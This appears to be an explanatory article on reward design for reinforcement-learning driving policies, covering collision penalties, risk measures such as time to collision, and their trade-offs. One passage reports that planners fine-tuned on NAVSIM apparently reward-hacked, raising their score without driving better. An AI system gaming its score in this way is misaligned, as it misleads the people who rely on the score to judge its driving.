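# Reward design for reinforcement-learning driving policies: rewarding safe states and penalising risky manoeuvres

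## How a driving policy learns from a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) that rates the result, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Systems trained this way have beaten human champions at Go, StarCraft II and drone racing. Researchers have also applied the method to self-driving cars, mostly in simulators, where crashes do no harm.

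Training produces a policy, a learned rule that maps what the car observes to what it does next. At each time step, a reward function scores the car's behaviour with a single number, and a person has to write that function. This is hard for driving because a good drive is safe, reasonably quick, comfortable and legal, and the one number has to cover all of these conflicting aims. Training does not push the policy towards any aim that the number leaves out.

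### States, actions and returns

A car is driving on a two-way road, and a delivery van is parked in its lane. Time advances in steps of half a second. The state at each step contains the relevant facts about the scene: the car's speed, its offset from the lane centre, the gap to the van, and the position and speed of the next oncoming car. The policy picks an action, such as keeping going, braking or pulling out. A transition then takes the scene to its next state, which depends partly on chance because the oncoming driver may or may not slow down. Finally, the reward function returns a number, in this example +1 for each step the car spends on the road and −50 for a collision.

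These four parts and a discount factor make up a Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes as the standard model of the problem. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include speeds as well as positions. A single camera image does not meet this condition because it doesn't show speed, so many designers feed the policy several consecutive frames.

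The learner maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones weighted less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a twenty-step drive without a crash has a return of 12.8. If the car hits something on the sixth step and the drive ends there, the return is −34.2. If the crash happens on the sixteenth step instead, the return is −12.4. The later crash lowers the return from the start of the drive by only a little over half as much as the early one, although the damage is the same, because discounting shrinks a penalty more the later it comes.

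Because outcomes are partly random, the learner works with average returns. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy, and the action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the car first takes action a and then follows the policy. If pulling out around the van ends in a crash on the sixth step one time in ten and otherwise goes well, its action value is 0.9 × 12.8 − 0.1 × 34.2, or about 8.1. Braking and waiting behind the van for the full ten seconds scores 12.8. With this reward function, the car should wait for as long as the van stays there, which is one reason designers also reward progress.

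Action values under the best possible policy obey the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\big]$$

In words, the value of acting now equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the best action after that. Learning algorithms can use this equation to lower the value of states that lead up to a crash, even when the penalty is given only at the moment of impact. Once a crash has become unavoidable, the last step before it is worth 1 − 0.95 × 50 = −46.5, the step before that −43.2, and so on. But the learner must crash from such states often enough to estimate their values. A close pass that ends safely adds no penalty to the average.

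Training runs in episodes, each from a starting position to a termination condition. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) tabulates these conditions for around 100 papers that use the CARLA driving simulator. Episodes end when the car collides, reaches its goal, runs a red light, strays too far from its path (by more than 2 to 3 metres, for example) or stands still for too long, often 30 to 60 seconds. Time limits range from 8 seconds for crossing an intersection to 300 seconds for a whole route. Termination is part of the incentive because it cuts off all later rewards. In the van example, the early crash lowers the return by 47 points, about 8 of which are +1 rewards the car missed.

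### What the policy controls

Motion planning is the part of a self-driving system that decides how the car should move, given its position, surroundings and destination. A learned policy can do this at several levels. At the highest level, it chooses a manoeuvre, such as overtaking a van, and conventional control software carries it out. It can also output a trajectory, a series of positions for the next few seconds. At the lowest level, it sets the steering and pedals directly, many times a second.

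The papers that Delavari and colleagues reviewed cover most of this range. Some policies choose from fewer than ten discrete actions, such as accelerate or turn left, and some from as many as 190 combinations of steering and throttle. Others output continuous values, typically a steering command between −1 and 1 and a second number that stands for throttle when positive and brake when negative. Hierarchical systems put a manoeuvre policy on top of a control policy. The level at which a policy acts affects what it can learn from a reward. If the policy chooses manoeuvres, a penalty for a bad overtake applies to one decision, but if it controls the pedals, the learning algorithm has to spread the same penalty back over dozens of small decisions.

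### DQN, DDPG and PPO

Most of the experiments on driving rewards use one of three algorithms, and results obtained with one do not automatically carry over to another.

A deep Q-network (DQN) learns action values. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to fit the Bellman equation on randomly drawn samples of past experience. The policy then takes the action with the highest estimated value, so the actions have to form a finite list. To explore, it acts at random with probability ε, which Mnih and colleagues lowered from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.

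*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which handles continuous actions such as a steering angle. One network (the actor) outputs the action, and another (the critic) estimates its action value. Training moves the actor towards actions with higher estimates. The actor always gives the same output for the same state, so exploration comes from noise added to the action. This noise is correlated from step to step to suit machines with inertia.

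PPO, proximal policy optimization, trains a policy that outputs probabilities and draws its actions from them, which builds exploration in. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, but remove the incentive to move it further once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. Designers can add an entropy bonus, which favours policies whose choices stay spread out. (It differs from an exploration bonus, which is a reward for reaching states that the learner has rarely or never visited.)

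Delavari and colleagues call PPO the dominant algorithm of its kind in driving research, and researchers usually choose it for its stability. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with PPO's limit on updates and −0.39 without it. DDPG is less stable. When Lillicrap and colleagues tried it on the racing game Torcs, some training runs produced a policy that could complete the circuit, while others with the same settings never produced a sensible one. If two reward functions are compared using only one run of each, the difference in results may therefore be due to chance.

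The algorithm can also change the reward before learning from it. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, to keep learning stable across games with very different scores. They noted that their program could then no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. On a driving task, this would make the penalty for a collision the same as the penalty for jerking the wheel. Exploration can also limit what the policy learns from a reward. If the noise added to the steering is too small for the car ever to drift into the oncoming lane, the policy learns nothing from a penalty for being there.

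### Four groups of reward terms

Most driving rewards are sums of several terms. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules.

The commonest safety term is the collision penalty, a negative reward given only when a crash happens:

$$r_{\text{safety}} = \begin{cases} -x & \text{if there is a collision} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

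The designer picks the collision penalty x by hand. If the penalty is fixed, a scrape at walking pace is penalised as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed, so some designers scale it with the car's speed v, as in −x(v² + 0.5). The penalty for a crash at 15 m/s is then about fifty times the penalty for one at 2 m/s.

A risk penalty is a negative reward given before any crash, when a measure of danger passes a threshold or rises. One measure is time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present motion. A typical term subtracts 1/TTC from the reward whenever TTC falls below some critical value. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a continuous term of this kind with the collision penalty, because with the collision penalty alone, a drive full of near misses gets the same safety score as a careful one. Few designers do so. Delavari and colleagues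 list about seventy papers with a collision penalty, two with a TTC penalty, and a handful that reward distance from obstacles or from the car in front.

Progress terms encourage the car to reach its destination. A common one penalises the difference between the actual and a desired speed, −|v − v_target|, where the target is usually the speed limit regardless of traffic or weather. Others reward distance covered, but a reward for plain distance also rewards a car for driving away from its destination. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer distance along the planned route. They also point out that progress and safety overlap, since a car takes on risk as soon as it starts moving.

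To keep the ride comfortable, designers penalise harsh acceleration, sharp steering or jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration a changes and can be penalised with −|da/dt|, for instance. Some penalise hard braking, which can reduce safety when the car needs to brake hard. Several of the reward functions in the review have no comfort term. Traffic-rule terms are mostly simple, such as a penalty equal to the amount by which the car exceeds the speed limit, −max(0, v − v_limit), or a reward for staying in lane.

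Lane-keeping shows how loose the grouping is. Abouelazm and colleagues classify it under traffic rules, while Delavari and colleagues call the penalty for straying from the lane centre a safety term. It is better to describe such terms by what they reward. A safe-state reward rewards the car for being in a state regarded as safe: on the road, near the lane centre, at a sensible speed. A simple version is 1 − |d|/d_max, where d is the offset from the lane centre and d_max is the largest offset allowed. The +1 per step in the van example is cruder, and neither formula takes the van or the oncoming car into account.

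### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

In 2025 and 2026, researchers use reinforcement learning for driving in two main ways. In the older one, the policy starts as an untrained network in a simulator and learns everything from the reward. The smallest common test is CarRacing, a top-down game in which a car follows a randomly generated track. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (*CARLA*, 2017) released the far richer CARLA simulator as open-source software. It has whole towns, changeable weather and a choice of sensors. More than 80% of the CARLA studies that Delavari and colleagues surveyed use algorithms that, like the three above, learn from experience without first building a model of how the world responds.

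The other way is to train a planner to imitate recorded human driving, then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning with a driving score as the reward. The recordings often come from nuPlan, a large dataset of real-world driving with a planning benchmark. NAVSIM, which builds on nuPlan, supplies camera and laser-scanner data for each scene and scores a planner's proposed trajectory with a formula that includes collisions, time to collision, comfort and progress.

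*DriveFine* (Dang, Ang and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. Its planner is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and text and outputs driving actions. For each scene, the planner samples a group of trajectories and NAVSIM gives each one a single score. Training then makes trajectories that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose that for the parked van the planner samples three trajectories, which pass the van, wait behind it and clip its corner, and that they score 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The average is 0.5, so training favours passing most, makes waiting slightly more likely and makes clipping the van less likely. The group's average replaces the learned value function used in PPO. The best version of DriveFine scored 91.8 out of 100 on the first edition of the NAVSIM benchmark, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers.

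Dang and colleagues found that starting a planner from human habits, rather than from nothing, only partly protects it from a flawed reward. Planners of a rival design that had been fine-tuned on NAVSIM's original score did markedly worse on the benchmark's extended score. Dang and colleagues attribute this partly to reward hacking, meaning that the planners had learned to raise their score without driving better. They were arguing for their own design, so their explanation needs an independent check, but the drop shows that a higher score on one formula need not carry over to another.

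## What rewards for safe states leave out

A reward of +1 per step on the road and −50 for a collision can give a careful drive and a dangerous one the same return. In one drive past the parked van, the car waits for a wide gap in the oncoming traffic and passes with room to spare. In another, it pulls out late, and the oncoming driver has to brake hard to avoid a head-on crash. Both cars stay on the road for all twenty steps and hit nothing, so both drives have a return of 12.8.

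A reward for speed can score a near miss higher than safer driving. The default reward in Farama Foundation's *Highway*, a task in the open-source traffic simulator highway-env, rises with speed between 20 and 30 m/s, adds a bonus for driving on the right-hand side, and gives −1 for a collision. A car driving at 30 m/s a few metres behind another earns twice the speed reward of a car that holds back at 25 m/s.

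Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that outcomes left out of a reward function have no effect on the reward. Their example is a reward for progress with no term for passenger experience, which can produce a car that accelerates and jerks its way to the destination. Likewise, if a function contains only safe-state rewards and a collision penalty, coming close to a crash lowers the reward only when it leads to one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, attribute the reckless driving of many trained policies to this gap.

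The review by Abouelazm and colleagues gives some idea of how common the gap is. It cites twelve works whose safety term is a plain collision penalty, and a few others that vary the penalty with what the car hit or how much damage it did, although damage is very hard to calculate outside a simulator. Another ten works include some measure of danger before a crash. Four of these extend the penalty to near-collisions, three use the distance to the nearest vehicle or obstacle, and three use time to collision. That is a far more even split than in Delavari and colleagues' lists of CARLA papers. But Abouelazm and colleagues cite these works as examples of each type, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

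Researchers have found no industry standard that defines safe driving in a form a reward designer could use. The two best-known standards, ISO 26262 and SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), deal with other aspects of vehicle safety. Each designer therefore has to decide what counts as unsafe.

### Safe states, risky states and risky manoeuvres

Safe-state rewards mostly depend on the car's own condition, so they can be high even when the car is in a risky state. A state is risky when nothing has gone wrong yet but a crash has become more likely. Wu and colleagues give the examples of a car close to the edge of the road, a car with an obstacle ahead, and a car near a turn that hides what comes next. A car in the exact centre of its lane, driving at the speed limit towards a stationary queue 20 metres ahead, is in a risky state but still gets the full lane-keeping reward.

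A risky manoeuvre is something the car does, such as cutting in late or braking hard, but a car can end up in a risky state because of another driver. For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s, 5 metres behind another, may have closed the gap itself, or the other driver may have just cut in front of it. The positions and speeds are the same in both cases, so a reward calculated only from them has to penalise both equally.

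A reward on states alone can distinguish safe states from risky ones, but it can penalise a risky manoeuvre only if the state includes some history. The alternative is to write the reward as a function of the state, the action and the next state, R(s, a, s′), as Knox and colleagues do. A designer can then penalise a lane change that leaves too small a gap to the car behind, without penalising the car when another driver has closed that gap. Hard braking also has to be judged together with the state, because it is dangerous with a lorry close behind but correct when a child steps into the road.

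Even a penalty for a risky state needs more information than most safe-state rewards use. A 20-metre gap between two cars poses no immediate danger if they are travelling at the same speed, but if the car behind is 10 m/s faster, they will collide in 2 seconds. Distance from the edge of the road must also be combined with the car's heading, because a car 30 centimetres from the edge may be driving parallel to it or straight towards it.

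*Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Cai and Hsu, 2021) uses a fuller state for driving in dense city traffic. It includes the position, velocity and heading of the car and each nearby road user, as well as each road user's intended route and whether they are attentive or distracted. Passing close to a distracted driver is riskier than passing an attentive one equally closely. Sensors cannot detect attention directly, so the system infers it from past movements. Li and colleagues list past trajectories and time to collision among the inputs designers give driving policies.

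In a simulator, the reward function can use facts that the policy never observes, such as whether another driver is distracted. This makes the penalty more accurate but harder to learn from. If two situations look identical to the policy and only one of them brings a penalty, the policy can learn to avoid both or neither.

### Why a collision penalty might be enough

The strongest argument against a separate risk penalty is that the learner compares average returns rather than single drives. If pulling out late past the van ends in a crash one time in a hundred, the crashes lower its value even on the ninety-nine occasions when nothing happens. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) calls this the key advantage of the Markov decision process, in which the action value lets the learner take the whole future into account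 when choosing what to do now.

*Rewards*, a page in the Farama Foundation's highway-env documentation, uses this argument to explain why the environment does not reward a safe following distance. The developers expect the policy to learn one anyway, because the car in front could brake at any time. The page presents this as a design principle and reports no experiment testing it.

Knox and colleagues give a more general reason to leave such terms out. Their rule is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". A reward for keeping away from other vehicles breaks this rule, since distance is a means of avoiding crashes. They call such terms reward shaping, and found them in 13 of the 19 publications they surveyed. But rewards for staying near the lane centre are shaping too, so the objection applies as much to many safe-state rewards as to risk penalties. The designers of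 one racing policy in the survey reported that their car missed the best line partly because it always tried to stay in the centre of the track. Li and colleagues warn that combining a lane-centre reward with safety terms can also make a car follow slow traffic indefinitely.

A simple calculation shows how the collision-only argument works. Suppose the car earns +1 for every step on the road, with a discount factor of 0.99. If it never leaves the road, its return is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which adds up to 100. Now suppose it leaves the road with probability p at each step, which ends the episode and costs a penalty P. The value V of driving this way satisfies

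$$V = (1-p)(1+\gamma V) - pP, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{1-p-pP}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With p = 0.001 and no penalty, V is about 91. The car loses 9 points only because leaving the road cuts off its future rewards. With a penalty of 100, V falls to about 82. A learner that estimates these values correctly will prefer the careful policy, although neither reward function has a term for risk.

The same calculation shows how much a single manoeuvre lowers the value. If a close pass has a probability q of ending in a crash and the car drives perfectly afterwards, the pass has a value of 100 − 200q with a penalty of 100. A one-in-a-hundred chance of crashing lowers the value by 2 points, so the car should take the pass only if it gains more than 2 points by doing so. A one-in-ten-thousand chance still lowers the value, but only by 0.02 points, and a neural network's estimates can easily be wrong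 by more than that.

### Delayed and rare crashes

The argument assumes that the learner gives later crashes their proper weight, but discounting reduces that weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 600 counts as 363 if it comes 50 steps after a decision, and only about 4 if it comes 500 steps after.

How serious this is depends on the length of a step. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use ten decisions a second, so 50 steps last 5 seconds. A late cut-in that ends in a crash will usually do so within that time, and discounting leaves more than half of the penalty. Discounting matters more for decisions with slower consequences. In their merging example, the car starts preparing 300 metres before a 100-metre merge area and drives at 16 m/s, so an episode lasts about 250 steps. A penalty of 600 at the end would weigh about 49 at the start. The racing game that Wu and colleagues used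 runs at 50 steps a second, so 500 steps last only 10 seconds.

A designer can raise the discount factor to 0.999, so that the penalty of 600 counts as 364 when it comes 500 steps later. But each decision's estimated value then depends on many more chance events, which makes the estimate noisier. Episodes can also be too short to include the consequences of a decision. Wu and colleagues note that a car trained on short episodes may drive diagonally across the track, because the episode ends before the car reaches the edge.

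Knox and colleagues treat discounting as an aid to learning and leave it out when they compare the value of different drives. On that view, a reward function with a large collision penalty can rank the drives correctly while the learner still undervalues a distant crash. The designer then needs to fix the learning, and a risk penalty is only one way to do that.

Rare crashes cause a separate problem because training samples often miss them. If the car leaves the road with probability 0.001 per step, about 90% of 100-step samples contain no departure, and in those the risky policy earns as much as the careful one. A batch of ten samples still has a 37% chance of containing no departure. Until a departure occurs, the samples provide no evidence of the danger, and a single departure can then sharply lower the risky policy's estimated return.

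Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, analyse this effect on the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy. They divide the data into normal events, whose contributions to the gradient average out to zero, and rare critical events, which contain the useful information. Discarding the normal events leaves the average gradient unchanged but removes most of the noise. If one sample in a million is critical, the gradient estimate from all events has at least a million times the variance of the estimate from critical events alone. They derive this figure by assuming that the size of a sample's contribution is unrelated to whether the sample is critical, which they think is most realistic early in training, when the network is still close to random.

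Raising the collision penalty makes a policy's average return harder to estimate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a policy that receives between −1 and 1 on a normal drive and −r on a drive with an accident, which happens with probability p. For accidents to outweigh the ordinary rewards, r has to be much larger than 1/p, but the variance of the return grows roughly as pr². With p = 0.001 and r = 10,000, accidents lower the return by an average of 10 points per drive, with a standard deviation of about 316. Estimating the average return with a standard error of 1 point would take around 100,000 drives. They want an accident probability nearer to one in a billion, and conclude that maximising expected reward cannot ensure safety on its own. They put hard safety constraints on a conventional trajectory planner and use learning only for higher-level decisions.

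Large penalties also make the value function harder to fit. Cai and Hsu penalise a collision at speed v by 1000 × (v² + 0.5), which is 36,500 points at their top speed of 6 m/s. The penalty for driving too slowly is at most 4 points per step. Values therefore change abruptly near a possible collision, and neural networks have trouble reproducing such jumps. To make learning easier without changing the reward, Cai and Hsu learn one value for collisions and another for efficiency and smoothness, then add them.

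Liu and Feng's analysis supports paying attention to near misses, but it doesn't directly support penalising them. They say that training on crashes alone may not work and that the data should also include near misses in which the car avoided a crash. They treat these near misses as successes to compare with the crashes, whereas a risk penalty lowers the reward for them.

Rewarding safe states and penalising risky manoeuvres are compatible if the reward distinguishes between the actions available to the car. When another driver cuts in, the car is in a risky state whatever it does next, and if every action incurs the same penalty, the penalty doesn't affect which one the policy chooses. If braking restores the gap and carrying on does not, a penalty on short gaps favours braking. But the penalty also lowers the value of the situations that led up to the cut-in, so the policy may learn to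 drive more defensively or to avoid busy lanes altogether.

### Near misses that never become crashes

The collision penalty is hard to learn from because crashes are rare and come some time after the manoeuvres that cause them. More training can in principle overcome this, but it does not help if near misses in the simulator never lead to crashes.

The highway-env argument depends on the car in front sometimes braking hard. If simulated drivers always brake gently and make room, following too closely and cutting in late lose no reward. The learned policy will treat both as safe, which they are in the simulator, and will be dangerous on a real road. Cai and Hsu partly guard against this by modelling attentive road users, who try to avoid collisions, and distracted ones, who keep to their intended path and present speed. Some late cut-ins in front of a distracted driver will therefore end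 in a crash.

The frequency of such behaviour also has to be realistic. Liu and Feng use one in a million as an example of how rare dangerous behaviour by other road users can be, and warn that small errors in modelling it can have fatal results. Suppose following too closely leads to a crash with probability one in a million per step. With a collision penalty of 100, the value of following too closely is 99.98, compared with 100 for keeping a safe distance. If following too closely also earns the car just 1% more reward per step, it gains about 1 point, fifty times the 0.02 points lost to the added risk. The collision penalty would have to be about 10,000 to cancel that gain, which brings back the problem of noise. If the simulator sets the crash probability to zero, no collision penalty can cancel it.

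### When a separate risk penalty is needed

A designer can decide what a risk penalty is for by imagining unlimited training in the same simulator, without discounting later crashes. If the best policy would then avoid near misses, the collision penalty already describes the task correctly, and a risk penalty only speeds up learning by giving the learner a signal at every close pass rather than only at the occasional crash. Knox and colleagues recommend keeping such shaping separate from the true reward and reporting the return with and without it. One form, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

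Speeding up learning can still make a large practical difference. If a policy makes ten decisions a second and crashes once in a million steps, it crashes about once every 28 hours of simulated driving. Collecting a thousand crashes would take about 28,000 hours. Without a risk penalty or some other source of information, the policy may finish training no safer than when it started.

If the best policy in the simulator would still have near misses, the reward function is incomplete and needs a risk penalty. This is the case when the simulated traffic is too forgiving or when near misses matter in themselves. The oncoming driver who had to brake for the car passing the van was frightened, even though nobody was hurt. Knox and colleagues include passengers' experience and effects on people in other cars among the outcomes that a driving reward may need to measure. A penalty for frightening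 another driver measures one of those outcomes, so it belongs in the true reward. Potential-based shaping would be the wrong tool here because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the designer wants that policy to change.

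## Choosing a measure of risk

A penalty for near misses needs a number that rises as a crash becomes more likely. Designers have several such measures to choose from, and the measures often disagree about which of two scenes is worse. Four scenes show the differences:

- Tailgating: the car is 5 m behind another, and both are doing 25 m/s.
- Catching up: the car is doing 15 m/s, 20 m behind one doing 10 m/s.
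- Queue ahead: the car is doing 20 m/s, 40 m from the back of a stationary queue.
- Passing: the car drives past an empty parked car at 10 m/s, leaving 1 m between them.

The queue is the most urgent hazard. Even braking hard, at 6 m/s², the car needs 33 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it has to start braking within a third of a second. Passing the parked car is nearly harmless.

| Measure | Tailgating | Catching up | Queue ahead | Passing |
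|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 5 m | 20 m | 40 m | 1 m |
| Headway | 0.2 s | 1.3 s | 2 s | none |
| Time to collision | none | 4 s | 2 s | none |
| Shortfall in stopping distance | 20 m | 5 m | 13 m | none |
| Risk field | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 1.99 |

### Distance and headway

The simplest measure is the distance d to the nearest road user. A typical penalty is −max(0, 1 − d/d_safe), where d_safe is the distance beyond which no penalty applies. With d_safe = 10 m, the car loses 0.9 points per step for passing the parked car and nothing for driving fast towards the queue. Distance works best at walking pace, where a small gap leaves little room for error.

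A designer can account for the car's heading by dividing its distance from the road edge by its speed towards that edge. A car doing 20 m/s at an angle of 2° to the road drifts sideways at 0.7 m/s, so it will cross a 30 cm margin in 0.4 s.

Headway is the time the car would take to reach the place where the vehicle in front is now:

$$h = \frac{d}{v}$$

Here d is the gap and v is the car's own speed. Headway clearly identifies tailgating, at 0.2 s. But the formula omits the speed of the vehicle in front, so the stationary queue gets a headway of 2 s, the gap that learner drivers are often told to keep.

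### Time to collision

Time to collision includes the speed of the vehicle in front, v_f:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v - v_f} \quad \text{if } v > v_f$$

Time to collision (TTC) is 4 s for a 20 m gap closing at 5 m/s, and 2 s for the queue. Abouelazm and colleagues report that TTC suits rewards better than distance or headway, because a small TTC marks a situation that needs an immediate response, while a small gap may not.

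The argument above concerns false alarms, but TTC's weakness is that it misses some dangers. Two cars driving 5 m apart at the same speed have no finite TTC. If the front car brakes at 6 m/s² and the car behind brakes just as hard but one second later, they collide 1.3 s after the front car starts braking. A penalty that starts at a TTC of 3 s would appear only about one second before impact, long after the rear driver made the mistake of following too closely.

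Two papers cover this blind spot by adding a distance term. *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy for highway lane changes with penalties of the form −c/TTC and −c/d for the vehicle ahead, the vehicle ahead in the target lane and neighbours to the side. If every constant c is 1 and only the vehicle ahead counts, the penalty is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 points for catching up and 0.20 for tailgating, the latter from the distance term alone. *How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025) does something similar for the middle of three vehicles in an emergency stop.

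The sign of the closing speed is easy to get wrong when calculating time to collision (TTC). In *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a roadside computer drives several connected cars through an intersection. The paper's TTC formula divides the distance between two vehicles by the absolute value of their relative speed. A car 20 m ahead that is pulling away at 5 m/s therefore gets a TTC of 4 s, the same as if it were getting closer at that speed.

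The formula as printed by Wang and colleagues has a worse problem, because it penalises opening gaps more than closing ones. Their penalty is −σ(−TTC/τ), where τ is a time scale and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. With τ = 1 s, a closing gap with a TTC of 4 s gets a penalty of 0.02. If the same gap is opening at the same rate, TTC is −4 s and the penalty is 0.98. Their policies still caused less harm in collisions than a method that picks the best constant deceleration, so either the program handles opening gaps separately or the other reward terms compensated for the error. A designer can avoid the problem by computing inverse TTC directly as max(0, v − v_f)/d, which is zero whenever the gap is steady or opening and never requires dividing by a zero speed difference.

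### Worst-case stopping distance

TTC assumes that everyone keeps their present speed. The worst-case stopping distance assumes instead that the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can, and gives the gap the car needs to stop behind it:

$$d_{\min} = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Here ρ is the reaction time, and b and b_f are the decelerations of the two vehicles. If the reaction time is 1 s and both vehicles brake at 6 m/s², two cars travelling at 25 m/s need a gap of 25 m. The tailgating car's gap is 20 m too short. The car approaching the queue needs 53 m and has 40 m.

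This is the only row in the table that flags all three dangerous scenes but not the parked car. It is too cautious in dense traffic, where other drivers will move into a 25 m gap and each cut-in brings a penalty. The result also depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. With 0.5 s instead of 1 s, the tailgating car needs a gap of only 12.5 m.

Abouelazm and colleagues suggest basing safety rewards on a formal model of this kind, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which works out worst cases for following another vehicle, moving sideways and giving way. They knew of no reinforcement-learning reward that used it.

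### Risk fields

A risk field gives every point on the road a danger value that is highest next to an object and fades with distance. In *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026), the value at distance d from another vehicle is

$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)(1 + \lambda\,\Delta v)$$

where σ sets how far the danger reaches, Δv is the relative speed and λ sets how much speed matters. The table uses σ = 10 m and λ = 0.1 per m/s, which are illustrative values.

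Liu adds similar values for leaving the lane, nearing the road boundary and uncomfortable driving. Liu calculates the lane value by dividing the car's offset from the lane centre by half the lane width and squaring the result, so it reaches 1 when the car's centre is over the lane marking. A field can therefore show danger from both vehicles and the road on one map, and the reward can use the map's values around the car or along the path it is about to take.

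The same formula ranks the four scenes almost backwards. The parked car scores 1.99 because it is close and the relative speed is 10 m/s. The queue scores 0.001 because the exponential is nearly zero at 40 m, and accounting for speed only triples it. The field is also circular, so a vehicle 5 m to the side counts as much as one 5 m ahead. Stretching the field into an ellipse along the direction of travel helps with both problems.

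Adding a field to a reward can also penalise the same thing twice. Liu's reward subtracts the field, which already includes lane offset and discomfort, and then subtracts lane offset and jerk again as separate terms. Liu reports better success rates and route completion than several standard learning algorithms achieve. But the full system also generates risky training scenarios and feeds failures back into them, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the field.

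### A threshold or a continuous penalty

A threshold penalty applies when the risk measure crosses a fixed line. If the car loses 1 point per step whenever TTC is below 3 s, it loses as much at 2.9 s as at 0.3 s, and a little braking does not reduce the penalty unless it brings TTC back above the line. The advantage is that the designer can state what is acceptable. At 3.1 s the car loses no points, so it has no reason to be more cautious.

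A penalty of 1/TTC below the 3 s threshold grows with the danger, but it still jumps from 0 to 0.33 at the threshold. It also has no upper limit. At a TTC of 0.1 s the car loses 10 points per step, so the risk penalty could exceed the collision penalty over the last few steps before an impact.

Yu and colleagues use an exponential penalty, −2 exp(−TTC/3), which avoids both problems. The car loses 0.53 points at a TTC of 4 s and 1.43 at 1 s, and never more than 2. But without a threshold, the penalty never quite reaches zero, and neither do Shu and colleagues' 1/TTC terms. The policy is therefore penalised slightly just for having other vehicles around, which can teach it to stay well back.

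A ramp between two thresholds combines the advantages. Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, use one for the time t between the car leaving a crossing point and another vehicle arriving there. The penalty is zero above 3 s and 1 below 0.1 s. In between it is

$$\left(\frac{3 - t}{2.9}\right)^2$$

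This gives 0.12 at 2 s and 0.48 at 1 s. The curve is flat where it meets the upper threshold, so a gap just below it is barely penalised, and each further reduction adds a larger penalty than the last.

### The most dangerous road user or all of them

When several vehicles are nearby, the designer has to combine several measurements into one penalty. Yu and colleagues add up the penalties for every pair of vehicles within a set radius. Five pairs with a time to collision of 4 s then add up to a penalty of 2.6 points, almost twice the penalty for a single pair with a time to collision of 1 s. The number of pairs also grows quickly, since six vehicles form fifteen pairs. A policy trained on such a sum may learn mainly to avoid dense traffic.

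Kamran and colleagues base the penalty on only the most dangerous vehicle, which keeps it between 0 and 1 however busy the road is. But other dangers can then go unpenalised. If a driver has cut in and the penalty is already at its maximum, the policy receives no further penalty for swerving close to a cyclist.

Adding the risks from different vehicles makes sense if each is a small crash probability. Five independent risks of 1% give a 4.9% chance of at least one crash, which is close to their sum of 5%. Penalties based on TTC or distance are not probabilities, so their sum does not approximate the chance of a crash. Adding also works when the car is caught between two vehicles, as in Wang and colleagues' emergency stop. Braking harder reduces the danger in front but increases it behind, and the policy can learn to balance the two if the penalty covers both. In dense traffic, counting only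 the most dangerous vehicle in each direction is a reasonable compromise.

### Danger out of sight

All of these measures require the car to detect another road user. At an intersection where a wall or a parked lorry blocks the view, the car may be in danger even when it detects nobody. Kamran and colleagues addressed this problem in 2020, when they knew of no earlier work that included risk in the reward function.

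Their policy is a DQN that chooses about twice a second between stopping, driving at 1 m/s and driving at 5 m/s. Its input includes up to five vehicles on crossing lanes. For each of up to two crossing lanes, its input also includes an imaginary car, placed at the nearest point the sensors cannot see and travelling at the highest speed allowed there.

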